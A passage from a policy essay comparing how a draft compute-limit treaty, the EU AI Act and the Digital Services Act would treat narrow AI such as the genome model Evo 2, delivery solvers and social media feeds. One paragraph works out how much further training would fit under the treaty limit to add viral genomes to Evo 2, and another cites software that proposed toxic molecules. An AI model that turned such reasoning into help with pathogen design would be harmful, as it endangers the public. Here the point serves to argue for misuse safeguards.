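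*40.3 billion × 9.3 trillion × 6 = 2.25 × 10²⁴*

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) gives the same estimate. The estimate does not adjust for the use of less precise numbers in some of the arithmetic, which takes less computing power. The treaty would not lower the count for this, because it counts either the actual operations or their equivalent at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

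The three sizes of Evo 2 fall into three different bands:

| Parameters | Letters of DNA | Operations | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 1 trillion | 6.6 × 10²¹ | Unrestricted |
| 6.5 billion | 2.4 trillion | 9.4 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 40.3 billion | 9.3 trillion | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited without an exemption |

The largest version of Evo 2 is in the same band as DeepSeek V3, a general-purpose language model that took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. DeepSeek V3 can write software and draft a plan, while Evo 2 can only continue or score a string of DNA letters. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, treating them alike is hard to justify except as a convenience.

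Few biological models are this large. Brixi and colleagues list one other above the limit, the protein model ESM 3 Large, which barely exceeds it. Specialised programs such as AlphaFold are typically much smaller. Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much computation as the largest specialised models.

The treaty would not affect the existing Evo 2, but its developers would need permission to train a similar model from scratch. Without it, the draft would presume that they were trying to create superintelligence. Article IV offers a way out by letting the technical body exempt safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its head considers safe. MIRI's *Summary* describes these as specialised runs, "such as for narrow safety or medical purposes". For a new Evo 2, the process might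 go like this:

1. The developers report the planned training in advance and give the technical body supervised access to the code and data.
2. The head of the technical body decides that a genome model counts as medical technology, or is safe for some other reason. The United States and China can each veto the exemption.
3. Inspectors from both countries check that the code uses only approved techniques, and give written permission.
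4. The technical body monitors the training and can pause it if the model shows worrying abilities.

The third step could be a problem because a biology project with a narrow purpose can still produce a general advance in AI. Evo 2 used a new design called StripedHyena 2, which ran up to 1.3 times as fast as a standard design on inputs of 16,000 letters and three times as fast on inputs of a million. If the method also worked for language models, it could make general-purpose AI cheaper to train, which Article VIII is meant to prevent. Officials would have to decide whether a threefold gain on very long inputs is dramatic enough to restrict.

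The limit is also a weak safeguard against misuse. Evo 2's developers left dangerous viruses out of its training data, but they warn that further training could undo this precaution. Under the treaty, anyone with a copy of the full model could train it on about 41 billion more letters before reaching 10²² operations. That is enough for about 8 million genomes of 5,000 letters, a typical length for a small virus. The treaty would therefore let a stranger add the viruses to the existing model, even though it would stop the developers from training a new one without them. Scher and colleagues designed the limit to prevent superintelligence, and this example shows that biological misuse needs separate rules.

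### The same model under European and American rules

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, also uses training computation, but only as a first indication of whether a model is general-purpose. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model may count as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. Evo 2's training took more than 20 times that many operations, but the model generates DNA sequences, so it probably doesn't qualify.

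The Commission's guidelines treat other specialised models the same way. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, a model for transcription, weather forecasting or gaming stays outside the rules if it lacks general abilities, even above the threshold. The law firm Freshfields adds that a model below the threshold may still count as general-purpose if it can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A test based on abilities fits the distinction between narrow and general systems better than the treaty's limit does, but it leaves more to an official's judgement.

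According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, a 2023 US executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequences, compared with 10²⁶ for most other models. The concern behind the order was misuse, which a narrow model can make easier. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, shortly before Evo 2 came out.

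### How the AI Act sorts systems by purpose

For most AI systems, the AI Act's duties depend on what the provider intends the system to do. The Act bans a few practices and classifies some uses as high-risk. Annex III lists high-risk uses in areas such as education, employment, essential services, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and make human oversight possible.

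Article 6(3) makes exceptions for systems that fall within a listed area but pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, a system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories;
- improve work that a person has already completed, such as polishing the wording of a letter;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, such as a teacher's unusually harsh grade, without replacing or influencing the original assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
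- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating or indexing the files.

These exceptions closely match the usual argument for narrow AI, which is that a limited task and a human decision keep the risk low. But a system in a listed area that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their health, performance at work or likely behaviour.

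The American tool that ranked patients by predicted cost evaluated individual patients, so the exception would not apply if a European public hospital used it to decide who was entitled to care. This would hold even if its maker said that the tool merely prepared for a doctor's decision. Denying the exception seems right, because the doctors who reviewed the tool's suggestions corrected very little. A private hospital might not be covered, because this part of the list applies only to public authorities and those acting for them.

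The EU AI Act has a separate rule for products. A program that diagnoses genetic disease is usually a medical device under EU law, and if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, the Act also treats it as high-risk. The exception in Article 6(3) does not apply to such a program, however narrow it is.

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The first were due in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The original bans have applied since February 2025, and the duties for general-purpose models since August 2025.

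### Scientific research

The AI Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university laboratory that builds a program to compare bacterial genomes therefore doesn't have to complete the Act's paperwork. If a hospital later uses the program to diagnose patients, research is no longer its sole purpose.

The exemption depends on why the developer made the system, regardless of how dangerous its output might be, so a model that designs viruses can qualify as easily as one that counts galaxies. Other laws cover the laboratory work, but they generally apply only once somebody handles a dangerous organism, and by then the hardest step, designing it, may already be done.

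### Software that isn't legally AI

Some optimisers fall outside the AI Act altogether. The Act defines an AI system partly by its ability to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. In February 2025 the Commission published guidelines on what this excludes:

- software that speeds up or approximates established methods of mathematical optimisation;
- basic data processing, such as sorting a spreadsheet or calculating totals;
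- programs that follow classical rules of thumb, such as a traditional chess program;
- simple predictions, such as using last year's average as this year's forecast.

The solver that divides 100 parcels between two drivers almost certainly falls outside the definition. BLAST probably does too, because programmers wrote its rules. DeepVariant learned from examples, so it is an AI system.

The line is less clear than the list suggests. The guidelines exclude some uses of linear regression, although it learns from data, and they treat long-established use as a sign that a method falls outside the definition. That may be reasonable, because people understand the weaknesses of older methods better. But a linear solver can assign one driver a ten-hour day whether or not it legally counts as AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the definition means.

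If the delivery firm replaces the solver with a model that learns from drivers' behaviour and gives more parcels to those who rarely take breaks, the system becomes high-risk, because Annex III covers systems that allocate work based on individual behaviour or personal traits. The firm can't rely on the exception for narrow procedural tasks, because the model profiles the drivers.

### The Digital Services Act

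A social media feed is an AI system, but Annex III of the AI Act doesn't list it. In 2023 the European Parliament voted to add the recommenders of very large social media platforms, but the final law left them out. The Act does ban manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and cause significant harm. A regulator would have to prove both the technique and the harm, which would be difficult if the feed's ranker only predicts clicks.

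The main rules for feeds are in the Digital Services Act. It defines a recommender system as one that automatically suggests information or decides its order, so the rules apply whether or not the software learns. Most online platforms must explain the main factors behind their rankings, and if they offer several ranking options, they must make it easy to switch. Those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

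- They must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user.
- They must assess the risks their services create every year, including risks to elections, children, and people's physical and mental health.
- They must take reasonable steps to reduce those risks, which can include changing the recommender.

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

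This law directly addresses the harms that the argument from narrowness leaves out. It also roughly accounts for who owns a system, because the largest platforms have the heaviest duties. It would impose no duties for a program that suggests papers to biologists inside one university.

### Regulators and courts on addictive design

The first case the Commission closed under the Act concerned TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching and liking videos. TikTok withdrew the reward programme from the EU, and the Commission made the withdrawal binding in August 2024. The programme was easy to act against because the company was openly rewarding people for continuing to watch.

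The Commission's case against the main TikTok app is more ambitious. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law. It objected to endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It said TikTok had not properly assessed the harm to users' wellbeing and might need to change its service's basic design. TikTok rejected the findings, which are not final.

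The Commission issued the first fine under the Act in December 2025, charging X €120 million. The fine concerned the blue tick for paying users, the register of advertisements and researchers' access to data. The Commission had not yet ruled on how X ranks posts, but it widened its investigation of the recommender the following month.

Meta offered a feed without profiling, but its apps switched back to the profiled feed when users closed and reopened them. In October 2025, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let Dutch users make a lasting choice, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom. Most people keep the default, so an option that switches itself off gives them very little protection.

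American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post, so lawyers have challenged the design of the apps instead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their apps as a child, and awarded her $6 million in total. Such a verdict compensates one person and doesn't bind other courts, but it gives companies a financial reason to change features that keep children watching.

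California uses a test that is easier to apply. Its law restricts "addictive feeds" for children and defines them mainly by whether they use information about the user to select or rank posts, so officials don't have to prove that a particular feed is addictive. The definition is crude, since it can cover a harmless personalised feed and miss a feed that shows everyone the same enthralling videos. A federal appeals court largely allowed the law to stand in September 2025.

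### The three applications under EU law

The usual examples of safe AI fare very differently in the EU, and the result depends more on how people use a program than on the program itself:

| Application | AI system? | Main EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing genomes with BLAST | Probably not | Data protection, if the DNA comes from identifiable people |
| A learned variant caller built only for research | Yes | Exempt from the AI Act |
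| A learned program that diagnoses genetic disease | Yes | Medical device law, usually with high-risk duties from August 2028 |
| A linear solver for delivery routes | Probably not | Ordinary law, such as limits on working hours |
| A model that assigns work by drivers' behaviour | Yes | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| The feed of a very large platform | Yes | The Digital Services Act, already in force |

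Of these, the EU regulates only the feed specifically as a recommender, and those rules apply whether or not the feed is AI.

### What each test misses

Counting computation is very useful because inspectors can do it before a system exists, even if they distrust its developer. But they can tell little from the count about what the system has learned. The software that proposed toxic molecules did so after a change to its scoring, without an enormous training run. A feed can also shift its users' opinions with a ranking model far below the treaty's limit.

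Regulating AI by its purpose makes it easier to leave harmless tools alone. However, the AI Act relies heavily on the purpose the provider states, and a customer may use the system for something else. The Act addresses this in part: a customer who turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one is treated as its provider. A list of purposes can also omit a harmful one. Pricing software that learns to keep prices high counts as an AI system, but the high-risk list doesn't include setting ordinary retail prices, so shoppers have to rely on competition law.

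Rules based on effects come closest to what people care about, but they require evidence that somebody has been harmed or is likely to be. The Commission took two years to reach a preliminary finding in its TikTok investigation. Platforms also write the first assessment of their own risks and have an interest in finding few. Regulators can work this way when people can change a feed and partly repair the damage. They couldn't wait for such evidence about an engineered pathogen or a system that people can no longer switch off.
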